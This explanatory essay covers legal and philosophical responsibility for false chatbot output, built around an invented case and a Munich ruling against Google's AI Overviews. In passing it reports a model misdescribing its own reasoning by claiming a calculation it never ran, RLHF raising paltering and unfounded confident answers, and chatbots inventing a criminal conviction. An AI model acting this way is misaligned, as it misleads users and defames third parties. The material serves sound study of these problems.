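# Who is responsible for a false statement nobody meant to make: law, philosophy and AI output

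## How a false statement can do harm when no one has lied

An unintended falsehood is a false statement that reaches an audience although nobody believed it false or meant to deceive. For example, a newspaper prints the wrong name under a photograph, a company director misremembers a statute, or a surveyor misreads a plan. Courts have long had rules on when a person who suffers a loss from such a statement can recover it from someone else. The question arises again with chatbots because a program composes the text, and often no employee reads it before the customer does.

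Take an invented case. A homeowner wants to put a rainwater tank on the flat roof of her garage. On the website of a building-supplies retailer she opens the chatbot and asks whether Dale Orrin, a local builder, would be a good choice for the job, whether she needs a permit, and whether the roof is strong enough for a 1,000-litre tank. She types in the roof's length and width but not the size of its joists. The reply contains these sentences:

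> Dale Orrin has a 2019 conviction for fraud. You do not need a permit for a roof tank. Your roof will bear a full 1,000-litre tank.

All three statements are false. Orrin has never faced a criminal charge. The town requires a permit for any tank on a roof. A thousand litres of water weigh a tonne, and the joists cannot carry it. The homeowner drops Orrin and shows the reply to two friends, who cancel jobs with him. She installs the tank herself, and the town fines her $2,000 for not having a permit. The first heavy rain fills the tank, the roof gives way, and the tank breaks the leg of a neighbour who is standing in his own driveway and has never seen the reply. Nobody at the retailer or the company that developed the underlying model wrote the three statements, read them beforehand or wanted them to appear. A line under the chat window reads "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

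### Lies, mistakes and indifference

Nobody in this story lied, at least on the usual definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted account has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner still lied. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying, even if there are none.

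The definition therefore excludes both honest and careless errors. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) uses the term "negligent falsehood" for a false claim made without taking enough care to find out whether it is true. Her example is a public health official who half remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are falling and announces it at a press conference without checking. A bartender who passes the same rumour to a friend may not be negligent, because how much a speaker should check depends on the speaker's role. An adviser at a building-supplies firm who answers a question about roof loads has a duty to check that is closer to the official's than to the bartender's.

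A careless speaker tries to get things right and slips, while an indifferent speaker does not try. Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, calls the indifferent speaker a bullshitter. He argued that a liar has to think he knows the truth in order to steer someone away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may happen to be true. Frankfurt thought this unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they do not know. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applies his word to Claude, the company's own model. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported having run a calculation, but the researchers, who could follow part of the computation inside the model, found no sign of one. The sentence about the roof may well be similar, an assurance about a load that was never calculated.

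Some philosophers define lying broadly enough to include speakers who are indifferent to the truth. Thomas Carson holds that it is enough if the speaker does not believe the statement to be true, and Seana Shiffrin writes that people who are agnostic about a claim lie when they assert it without qualification. Philosophers also dispute whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, hoping that no one will believe it, seems to many of them to be lying. Under either revision, nobody in the homeowner's case lied. Shiffrin's agnostic has at least considered the claim and asserted it, whereas no employee of either company had thought about whether Orrin had a criminal record. If the retailer had instructed its chatbot to tell customers that Orrin was a convicted fraudster, the retailer would have lied through the chatbot.

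Researchers have also applied the definition to the models themselves. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if the model is under no direct pressure to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. A model lies when it contradicts that belief with the aim of getting the listener to accept what it says. Hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported by the model's sources, do not count as lies. By this standard, the sentence about Orrin is merely inaccurate if the chatbot would give the same answer to a neutral question on another day. It might well be a lie if the chatbot would normally answer that Orrin has no record, and reported a conviction only because the retailer's instructions pushed it to discourage customers from hiring outside builders. This distinction depends on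 the word "belief", and whether language models have beliefs is disputed.

### The scale of fault

Lawyers use more categories than "lie" and "mistake". In *Does the First Amendment Protect Falsehoods?*, Sunstein (2022) sorts people who say false things by whether they are lying, reckless, negligent, or reasonable but mistaken. Courts use much the same scale for harmful conduct in general, though they often separate wanting a result from merely knowing the facts. The table applies this scale to the sentence about the roof, as if a human employee of the retailer had typed it.

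| Level of fault | What it means for a false statement | The employee and the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The speaker wants to mislead | He knows the roof is too weak and wants to sell a tank |
| Knowledge | The speaker knows the statement is false, whatever the motive | He knows the roof is too weak and just wants to end the conversation |
| Recklessness | The speaker is aware that the statement may well be false and makes it anyway | He realises that he has no idea and types "will bear" regardless |
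| Negligence | The speaker takes less care than a reasonable person in that position would | He believes the roof is strong enough but never asks about the joists |
| Strict liability | The injured person need not prove intent or carelessness | He took every reasonable precaution and was still wrong |

These boundaries are less clear than they look in a table. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp describes recklessness as one of the oldest and most poorly understood concepts in Anglo-American tort law (the law of civil wrongs). He places it somewhere between negligence and intentional misconduct, and notes that courts have not defined it precisely in two hundred years. The line between recklessness and negligence can matter a great deal, because fraud covers reckless false statements but not merely negligent ones.

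English law settled in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a person who makes a false statement honestly believing it is true does not commit fraud. The Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company had an Act of Parliament that allowed it to move its carriages by animal power and, if the Board of Trade consented, by steam. In February 1883 its directors issued a prospectus saying that the Act gave the company the right to use steam instead of horses, without mentioning the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused to allow steam except on certain parts of the line, the company went into liquidation, and Peek sued five directors for deceit, the civil claim for fraud. The directors testified, in various ways, that they had thought the consent was as good as given, and the trial judge believed them. The Court of Appeal still held them liable because they had no reasonable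 basis for their belief, but the House of Lords reversed that decision and cleared them.

Lord Herschell gave the leading judgment. He held that a claimant proves fraud by showing that the defendant made a false statement knowingly, or without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it was true or false. Motive is irrelevant, so someone who knowingly tells a falsehood for others to act on commits fraud even without wishing to cheat or injure them. But an honest belief defeats the claim, however poor the grounds for it, and a false statement that results from a lack of care "falls far short of" fraud. Herschell added that if a belief had no reasonable foundation, a court can infer that the speaker never really held it. A speaker who shuts his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids inquiring into them, is as fraudulent as one who knows the statement is false. Herschell thought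 the directors' mistake was an easy one to make. A General Hutchinson had made the same mistake about the company's powers in a report to the Board of Trade.

Herschell reached this result with some reluctance. He saw much to be said for making carelessness in a prospectus a wrong in itself, but he thought Parliament should make that change, and that judges should not do so by stretching the meaning of "fraud". LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, a summary on a student law site updated in March 2026, still presents the case as the foundation of the English law of deceit.

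Herschell's reasoning does not make every sentence a chatbot produces fraudulent, although the phrase "without belief in its truth", read literally, would cover them all if programs have no beliefs. He explained that listeners assume a person who makes a statement for them to act on believes it, and that the fraud consists in claiming a belief that one is conscious of not having. Fraud therefore requires someone to be conscious of lacking the belief, and in the homeowner's case nobody was. The companies' general knowledge is harder to deal with. Managers who run a chatbot know that some of its answers will be false, but not which ones. That seems quite different from shutting one's eyes to a particular fact, and *Derry v Peek* does not settle how to treat it. If such knowledge amounts to fault at all, it probably fits better under negligence, where the question would be how much care was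 reasonable.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous collection of text and adjust the numbers until the program assigns high probability to text of that kind. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. To produce a reply, the program computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This process allows for planning. When Anthropic examined how one of its models wrote rhyming couplets, it found that the model chose a rhyme word before starting the second line. But no step involves consulting a court register, a town's building code or a table of joist strengths, unless the developer or the retailer has connected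 the model to such a source. Even then, the model composes its sentences in the same way.

Some of them are false partly because the training text contains errors, which models reproduce. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training document were correct. Producing only valid sentences is at least as hard as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and they showed that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that sorting task, subject to some usually small corrections. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Whether a small-town builder has a criminal record is also a fact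 of this sort. Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude that fits the builder's case. Claude declines to answer by default, but internal signals that mark a name as familiar switch that default off. Sometimes a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, and it then makes up a plausible answer. The permit sentence may have a different origin. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a false continuation can become more probable than the correct one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or appears there in inconsistent forms, as a single town's rule on roof tanks probably would. The roof sentence needed a calculation and a joist size that the homeowner never supplied. A model could have answered "I don't know" to all three questions, and Kalai and colleagues say that false answers are not inevitable, though most of the tests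 that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

### The parties and their losses

Five parties appear in the example. The developer built the model. The deployer, here the retailer, offered its customers a chatbot that runs on that model. (One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.) The homeowner is the user, who asked the question and read the answer. Orrin is the subject, the person a statement is about. The neighbour is a bystander, who took no part in the conversation but was affected by its consequences.

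The three people suffered different kinds of loss, and the false statements harmed them in different ways. Orrin lost his reputation, and work with it, because other people believed a sentence he knew was false. The homeowner lost money because she believed the sentence about the permit. The neighbour was physically injured without having read or believed any false statement. Advice to double-check the chatbot could therefore have protected Orrin and the neighbour only if someone else had followed it.

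*Economic Harm*, a chapter from a torts casebook, observes that courts have protected purely economic interests less extensively than the physical security of persons and property. American rules on careless misinformation reflect this difference. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, covers physical harm and financial loss in separate sections. Under the physical-harm rule, which appears in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably acts on it. This includes harm to third persons whom the speaker should have expected the action to put in peril, such as a neighbour beside an overloaded roof. In a 2024 case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, both sides argued from the financial rule, but the judge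 applied the physical-harm rule because the claimant's complaint was that a car dealer's misstatement had put him at risk of injury. The judge also noted that Pennsylvania courts have warned against expanding the financial rule.

Courts and scholars can choose from five main answers to the question of who should bear the losses of Orrin, the homeowner and the neighbour. A court could accept one answer for the builder's claim and another for the neighbour's.

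- Nobody asserted anything, since a program without beliefs cannot put a claim forward as true and no human being put these claims forward either.
- The company spoke, because it gave the chatbot the job of answering customers and must stand behind the answers as it would behind a spokesperson's.
- The company was careless, having taken less trouble over the accuracy of the answers than a reasonable business would when people are likely to act on them.
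- The company sold a defective product, and a flaw in the chatbot's design or warnings makes it liable however careful it was.
- The reader should have checked, given the warning on the screen and the ease of telephoning the town hall.

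## Whether something without beliefs can assert anything

The first of the five answers is that nobody asserted that Dale Orrin had a conviction for fraud. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and that takes more than producing the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that the logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. A person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" does not claim that it is raining. An actor who announces on stage that he is in the biology department does not claim to be there. The sentence about Orrin could likewise look like an assertion without being one.

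A few philosophers think the words in a chatbot's reply mean nothing at all, so for them the question of assertion doesn't arise. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi co-wrote, argues for this view while accepting that models produce fluent and informative text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains that the view is hard to dismiss because, on orthodox theories, meaningful language requires a speaker with certain intentions, and there are good reasons to think chatbots have none. It nevertheless defends the view that their sentences express propositions and can be true or false. The homeowner's friends understood the sentence about Orrin in the ordinary way, since they cancelled their jobs with him. Most of the debate takes it for granted that the output has meaning and is about whether anyone asserted anything.

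### What a speaker has to do

Some theories define assertion by the speaker's state of mind. Paul Grice's 1957 account of meaning converts easily into a definition of this kind. To assert a claim, the speaker must intend the listener to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe the claim partly because of that recognition. If a clerk at the retailer told the homeowner about a conviction, he would normally meet all three conditions. He would want her to believe it partly because she could see that he was telling her. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish hold that a speaker who asserts a claim expresses a belief in it and an intention that the listener believe it too. On their account, expressing an attitude means intending the listener to take one's words as a reason to think one has it, which a liar can also do.

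A language model probably fails both tests. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite experiments in which researchers found compact patterns inside models that correspond to tasks such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering the pattern. Such a pattern functions partly like an intention, but it is far from a plan to change the homeowner's mind by getting her to recognize that plan. People may fail these tests too. A suspect who keeps repeating his story to the police, with no hope that anyone will believe it, is surely asserting it. Williams and Bayne also point to evidence that adults often talk without working out what the listener is thinking.

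Belief is a more basic requirement. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". A speaker need not believe the particular claim. Jennifer Lackey describes a firmly creationist teacher, Stella, who knows that the evidence favours Darwin and so tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella asserts this without believing it, and seems right to do so. However, she does it by setting aside one of her beliefs, which something with no beliefs could not do.

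Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a rule instead: "One must: assert p only if one knows p." In support, he notes that "How do you know that?" is a natural reply to almost any claim, and that it seems wrong to tell someone her lottery ticket has lost merely because the odds were long. Other philosophers propose weaker rules, which require only that the claim be true, or justified, or believed by the speaker. The rules differ on honest mistakes. Suppose a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have just taken it. He has broken the knowledge rule, though he may have an excuse, but he has done nothing improper under the justification rule. This resembles the difference between strict liability and negligence, although here the speaker faces criticism rather than damages.

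Experiments have not settled which rule people follow. In 2013 John Turri asked participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, so she believes she owns one. Most participants said she should not tell a guest that she has one. When later researchers asked whether such a statement was permitted or appropriate, most participants accepted false statements that had good grounds. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann argued that Turri's participants had interpreted "should" as asking what would achieve Maria's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the newest studies favour the justification rule but calls for more research.

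The sentence about Orrin breaks the knowledge, truth and justification rules because the conviction is invented, but it can still be an assertion. On Williamson's view, an utterance is an assertion if the knowledge rule applies to it, and lies are assertions that violate the rule. Whether a chatbot asserts anything then depends on when the rule applies. Peter Pagin compares assertion to chess, which nobody can play unless the rules of chess are in force. Some philosophers say the speaker must understand the rule or commit to it, while others say people must be able to penalise the speaker for breaking it. Williamson's rule alone therefore doesn't settle whether chatbots make assertions. People also complain about slow clocks, so users' complaints about false answers don't settle it either.

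A speaker can escape the rule by reading aloud. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models apply the norms of assertion, treats reading aloud as a separate act with its own norm, which requires the reader to say what is printed but not to have a view on whether it is true. Someone who is quoting or acting also doesn't present the content as their own claim. This exemption might cover a chatbot that merely recited its training text. But the sentence about Orrin may never have appeared in any document, and it was presented as an answer to the homeowner's question.

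Commitment accounts focus on the obligations a speaker takes on by making a claim. Charles Sanders Peirce held that a person who asserts something becomes liable to legal or moral penalties if it is untrue and they have no sufficient excuse. William Alston added that the speaker must take on this liability knowingly. Robert Brandom replaced the liability to penalties with a commitment to defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and held that the speaker also entitles listeners to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane specified that a speaker can meet a challenge by giving adequate grounds, referring the challenger to another person whose word the speaker relied on, or withdrawing the claim. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compared Peirce's approach with Brandom's and found Brandom's more defensible.

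Chatbots go through this routine quite well. If the homeowner had typed "How do you know that?", the chatbot might have named a court, or apologised and withdrawn the statement. The court might have been as fictitious as the conviction, but human speakers bluff too. It is harder to say who has taken on any obligation. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* stresses that a speaker owes the truth to particular people. In one of its examples, a digital assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, which is the time in Hong Kong. When the user complains, the assistant promises to be more careful. Somebody seems to owe this user something, but the assistant does not seem capable of owing it. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, raises the same doubt about machine apologies. An apology expresses remorse and takes responsibility, whereas a chatbot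 produces the words because people say such things.

### The case that models assert nothing

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) use Brandom's account to argue that machines cannot assert anything. They reason that to assert a claim is to do something for which other people can hold one responsible, and that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. For the second premise, they rely on a near consensus among writers on AI ethics and add their own reason, that remorse and punishment make no sense for a thing without an expressive face and body. A reader who rejects that reason can still accept the argument if they agree that machines are not moral agents.

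Sparrow and Flenady illustrate the argument with Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "Rawk! That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But the parrot has made no claim, because its squawk does not commit it to saying that the thing is coloured or to denying that it is green. Chatbots, however, easily draw both inferences. Sparrow and Flenady reply that a grasp of concepts also shows in action. A two-year-old who walks into a room and says "The house is on fire", with no thought of leaving, cannot really mean it, and ChatGPT, they write, cannot stop when a light turns red. This reply seems weaker than the rest of the argument, because a program connected to a car's brakes could stop at a red light, and nobody would think that made it more blameworthy, so the argument works better if it rests on responsibility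 alone.

Sparrow and Flenady also conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for the machine. The parrot example suggests a weaker conclusion. If a parrot's reliable squawk is evidence of a red object, then the output of a chatbot with a good record on building permits is evidence about permits, whether or not the chatbot asserts anything. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person can observe a machine over time and form beliefs from its record, but they hold that the observer is then responsible for those beliefs. The homeowner had made no such observations and took the chatbot's word, although on their view a chatbot cannot give its word.

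Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar result without relying on moral agency. To assert something, they argue, a speaker must produce outputs with a descriptive function, roughly the job of being true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, because its outputs may have no function beyond being statistically likely. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

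As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, a sanction requires that people keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. The third condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn defend it with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The reports change its behaviour but don't punish it, because nothing that happens to it is bad for it. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They saw little reason to think that the chatbots of the time met either requirement.

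This is probably the strongest argument on the sceptical side, since it requires neither a human body nor a particular theory of belief. It also fits the homeowner's case. She could press a thumbs-down button under the sentence about the roof, and the developer might use her rating to train a better model, which would be recalibration. The retailer, by contrast, has credibility to lose, because it loses customers if its chatbot becomes known for inventing things.

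In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) explains why it feels as though someone is speaking. Users take part in a make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who makes statements, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. On this view, people can learn something real through the pretence. Williams and Bayne object that it leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the case of the homeowner, who was asking about a real roof and acted on what she read.

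### The case that some models assert, or nearly do

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking machine assertion seriously. First, being informative is arguably part of chatbots' purpose and helps explain why people keep using them. Second, chatbots switch between modes. If the homeowner had asked for a short story about a crooked builder, a line about a fraud conviction would have been fiction. People who complain of hallucination already assume that some outputs, unlike stories, present things as facts. Third, chatbots explain and defend what they have said, mostly avoid immediately contradicting it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. Williams and Bayne don't regard this behaviour as proof that chatbots make assertions.

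Williams and Bayne also cite some evidence from inside the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) studied two models from the LLaMA family and found patterns in the numbers a model computes as it reads, called directions, that tracked whether statements were true. When they shifted the numbers along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne conclude that models probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. If that is correct, "something without beliefs" may be too simple a description of the chatbot. The finding doesn't show whether a model had any such state about Orrin.

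Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is not quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is on the way to it, as a child taking a few hesitant steps is on the way to walking. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, because a person either makes a bet or doesn't. Williams and Bayne reply that children acquire the underlying abilities piece by piece. On their view, the self-calibrating thermometer is not a proto-asserter, because it cannot explain its readings, change modes or understand its output.

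Degrees make good sense for understanding and belief, but less for sanctions. Williams and Bayne count a chatbot that meets two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions as partly sanctionable, but the missing condition is the one that distinguishes punishment from repair. The proposal is also of limited use to Orrin. A toddler is not answerable for the consequences of a false statement, and a proto-asserter has no money to compensate Orrin for the jobs he lost.

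Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would revise the theory of assertion so that it can cover AI systems. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) they describe "anthropocentric abstraction", in which philosophers strip the accidentally human features from a concept such as assertion until it can apply to AI. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither construct the revised theory nor show that it would be better than the existing ones. If the revision also removes answerability, a machine could assert something in the new sense without anyone being answerable for it.

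In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2018), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller offered an earlier compromise, that machines give "quasi-testimony". A machine's output counts if its designers built it to produce output that seems enough like testimony, and if the output conforms to a norm similar to those for human testimony. Loudspeaker announcements and the time stamps on digital photographs qualify. Freiman and Miller listed several differences between machines and human speakers, including that machines are not playful and cannot easily switch to contexts for which nobody programmed them. Chatbots have since made both differences much less convincing. The conformity requirement is also a problem. Read strictly, it may exclude the sentence about Orrin, because an invented conviction conforms to no plausible norm of testimony. Under Williamson's rule, by contrast, a bad assertion is still an assertion.

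*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that chatbots assert things. On this account, a model that answers "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar has claimed knowledge it does not have and led the user to rely on it. This describes the effect on the user well, but Butlin and Viebahn dispute the assumption that the model asserts anything. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, proposes that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people are tempted to say both that chatbots assert and that they don't. That seems right as a description of the debate, but a court or legislature would still have to decide which conception matters for the loss it is considering.

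### Bullshit

Some philosophers avoid the word "assertion" and ask what kind of talk AI output is. Frankfurt's bullshitter, as the previous section explained, does not care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt added that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, or even about his own beliefs. But he necessarily tries to hide what he is up to, according to a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. For example, a student who bluffs through an oral exam wants the examiner to think that he is trying to get the answer right.

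In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this account to ChatGPT. They argue that it is neither lying nor hallucinating when it produces falsehoods, because such programs cannot themselves be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They think the label matters because descriptions of a new technology influence how policymakers and the public understand it.

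Hicks and colleagues distinguish two senses of "bullshit", which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) summarises. "Soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. They argue that chatbots clearly meet at least one of these definitions. The soft one is much easier to defend, because they say in their paper, and repeat in their *Correction* (2024), that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all. But soft bullshit does not require the concealment that Frankfurt thought essential. A chatbot with no purposes has none to conceal, so it is not much like the bluffing student.

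If fine-tuning for correctness gives a model's outputs the function of being true, as Butlin and Viebahn allow, the system as a whole is not simply indifferent to truth, even if it cares about nothing. Marks and Tegmark's results support this, since the models they studied computed something about truth and their outputs depended on it. *Machine Bullshit* measures indifference with a "Bullshit Index" and finds that it tends to be higher after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's ratings of answers. This training also made paltering, the use of true but misleading statements, more frequent and more harmful. *The Polite Liar* explains that the training rewards answers that satisfy users, whether or not the model has any grounds for them. If training can raise or lower the indifference, a developer has some control over it, and the label "bullshit" describes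 a particular product better than it describes language models in general.

The label also does not make the retailer guilty of fraud, because fraud under *Derry v Peek* depends on a person's state of mind, not a program's.

### Whether people say that a robot lied

Ordinary speakers seem less troubled by these questions than philosophers. For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and kept the 333 who passed the checks. They read about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that he was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. In one version the manager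 was in her office. In another she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was true by accident.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. In every version, about three-quarters or more of the participants thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when the statement was accidentally true, a larger share said this of the human. Kneer found no significant difference in how much participants blamed the robot and the human employee on a seven-point scale.

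The result shows that people do not reserve the word "lie" for human beings. It shows less about chatbots, because participants read that Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" that she is in her office, so they did not have to decide whether a machine can have beliefs. None of them read about a machine that had simply got something wrong. Kneer does cite earlier work in which most people ascribed knowledge to a machine in the literal sense, even when they could have said that it had "knowledge" only in quotation marks. Kneer also asked only about Ken, not about whether the hotel or the robot's manufacturer deserved blame.

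A later experiment, described in *Robots that lie* (Gillham, 2024), also dealt with deliberate deception. Researchers asked people what they thought of three scenarios in which robots deceived someone. Johansen, in a summary from Queensland University of Technology, reports that people would sometimes allow a robot to lie for the greater good. People who judge a robot's lie by its purpose are treating the robot as a speaker, but they can't judge an error that way when it has no purpose, as with the sentence about Orrin.

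### If nobody asserted it

Even if the sceptics are right and the chatbot asserted nothing, the homeowner still believed that she needed no permit, the town still fined her, and Orrin still lost his customers. A thermometer that reads two degrees low asserts nothing either, but a patient may go untreated because of it, and it would be natural to ask who made it and who checked it. If the chatbot asserted nothing, we can't treat it as a speaker who must answer for its words, but a company may still have been careless in offering the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot may still have been defective.

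It could even shift attention to the wrong person. Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's output becomes a claim when a person vouches for it. If neither company vouched for the sentence about Orrin, the first person to do so may have been the homeowner, when she showed the reply to her friends. She was less able than the retailer or the developer to find out how often the chatbot invents convictions. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that people who want to rely on a machine may hold someone responsible for its accuracy who never agreed to vouch for it and perhaps could not have checked it. An engineer at the developer who had never heard of Orrin might fairly raise that objection. The objection is much weaker for a business that chose to let the program answer its customers. Such a business may also have asserted the sentence by proxy, even though the program itself can assert nothing.

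## The view that the company speaks through its chatbot

A company cannot talk or write, so it makes assertions through a director, a press officer, a printed label or a recorded message. According to the second answer, the retailer made a claim about Dale Orrin through a program in the same way. The sceptics' objections to machine assertion do not count against this view, because it holds that the retailer made the claim, not the program.

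### Speaking by proxy

In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig asks how one person's announcement can be something that a whole group does. He answers that people recognize the role of spokesperson, and that words uttered in that role count as the group's announcement. The group contributes by appointing the spokesperson, who supplies the words.

A group can state something that none of its members believes. Suppose half of a bank's directors expect the economy to grow by 1% and the other half expect 3%, and they agree to publish a forecast of 2%. The bank has forecast 2%, although no director believes the figure and the press officer who reads it out may have no view. If a journalist challenges the forecast, the bank has to defend or withdraw it. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* (2018) that a group can assert something even when no individual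 does, and that the typical features of assertion then belong to the group alone.

In Lackey's central kind of group assertion, a spokesperson has authority to convey information about a subject and uses it to convey a particular claim. This authority extends to statements that nobody foresaw. A press officer answers questions without having each answer approved, but if she gives the wrong opening date for a new shop, the firm has given the wrong date. By the same reasoning, a retailer that sets up a chatbot to answer questions about roof tanks has authorised its answers on that subject, including the mistaken ones.

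The sentences about the roof and the permit fit this account well, but the one about Orrin is harder. A press officer at a building-supplies firm who volunteers that a local builder is a convicted fraudster is arguably gossiping, not speaking for the firm. But the retailer put up a chatbot that accepts any question, and the homeowner had no way of knowing which topics it was meant to cover. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be bound by a human agent who exceeds his instructions if the firm itself led outsiders to think he had the power to do what he did. On that approach, how the retailer presents its chatbot matters more than what its managers privately wanted it to discuss. If the homeowner had typed "Write that Dale Orrin is a crook" and the chatbot had done so, however, she would have a better claim than the retailer to be the author.

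Lackey's definition also requires the spokesperson to intend to convey the information, and a chatbot may have no intentions. Philip Nickel offers a way around this problem in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), which is about an earlier generation of text-writing programs. He accepts that such programs can compose fairly original messages, and proposes that law or convention assign responsibility for those messages to another party. Chirag Arora, in *Proxy Assertions and Agency* (2024), denies that talking devices assert anything themselves and treats their output as proxy assertion.

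These proposals slightly extend the idea of a proxy. When a human spokesperson says something false, the firm has decided to appoint her and she has decided to say it. With a chatbot, the only decision is the firm's, to deploy it. Whether that decision makes the chatbot's statement the firm's own depends partly on convention, and German courts have started to establish one.

### The Munich order against Google

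In January 2026 a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), produced an AI Overview, the machine-written text above Google's ordinary results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as one that was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps, kept changing its name and could not be reached by telephone. A second search six days later produced a similar overview, which added an accusation of billing for telephone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business.

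The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February by letter and email, then again through Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later. On 28 May the Regional Court Munich I ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

German law allows people to demand that an "interferer" (*Störer*) stop infringing their rights, and LG München I set out who qualifies. A direct interferer causes the infringement by his own conduct, while an indirect interferer willingly contributes to it in some way, for example by supporting or exploiting an independent third party's actions despite having had the legal power to prevent them. Neither needs to be at fault.

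The lack of a fault requirement is less harsh than it sounds, because the order only requires Google to stop, not to pay for lost customers. A claim for damages under the German Civil Code would generally require intent or negligence. A similar order would stop the retailer from repeating the sentence about Orrin but would not replace the income from the jobs he lost.

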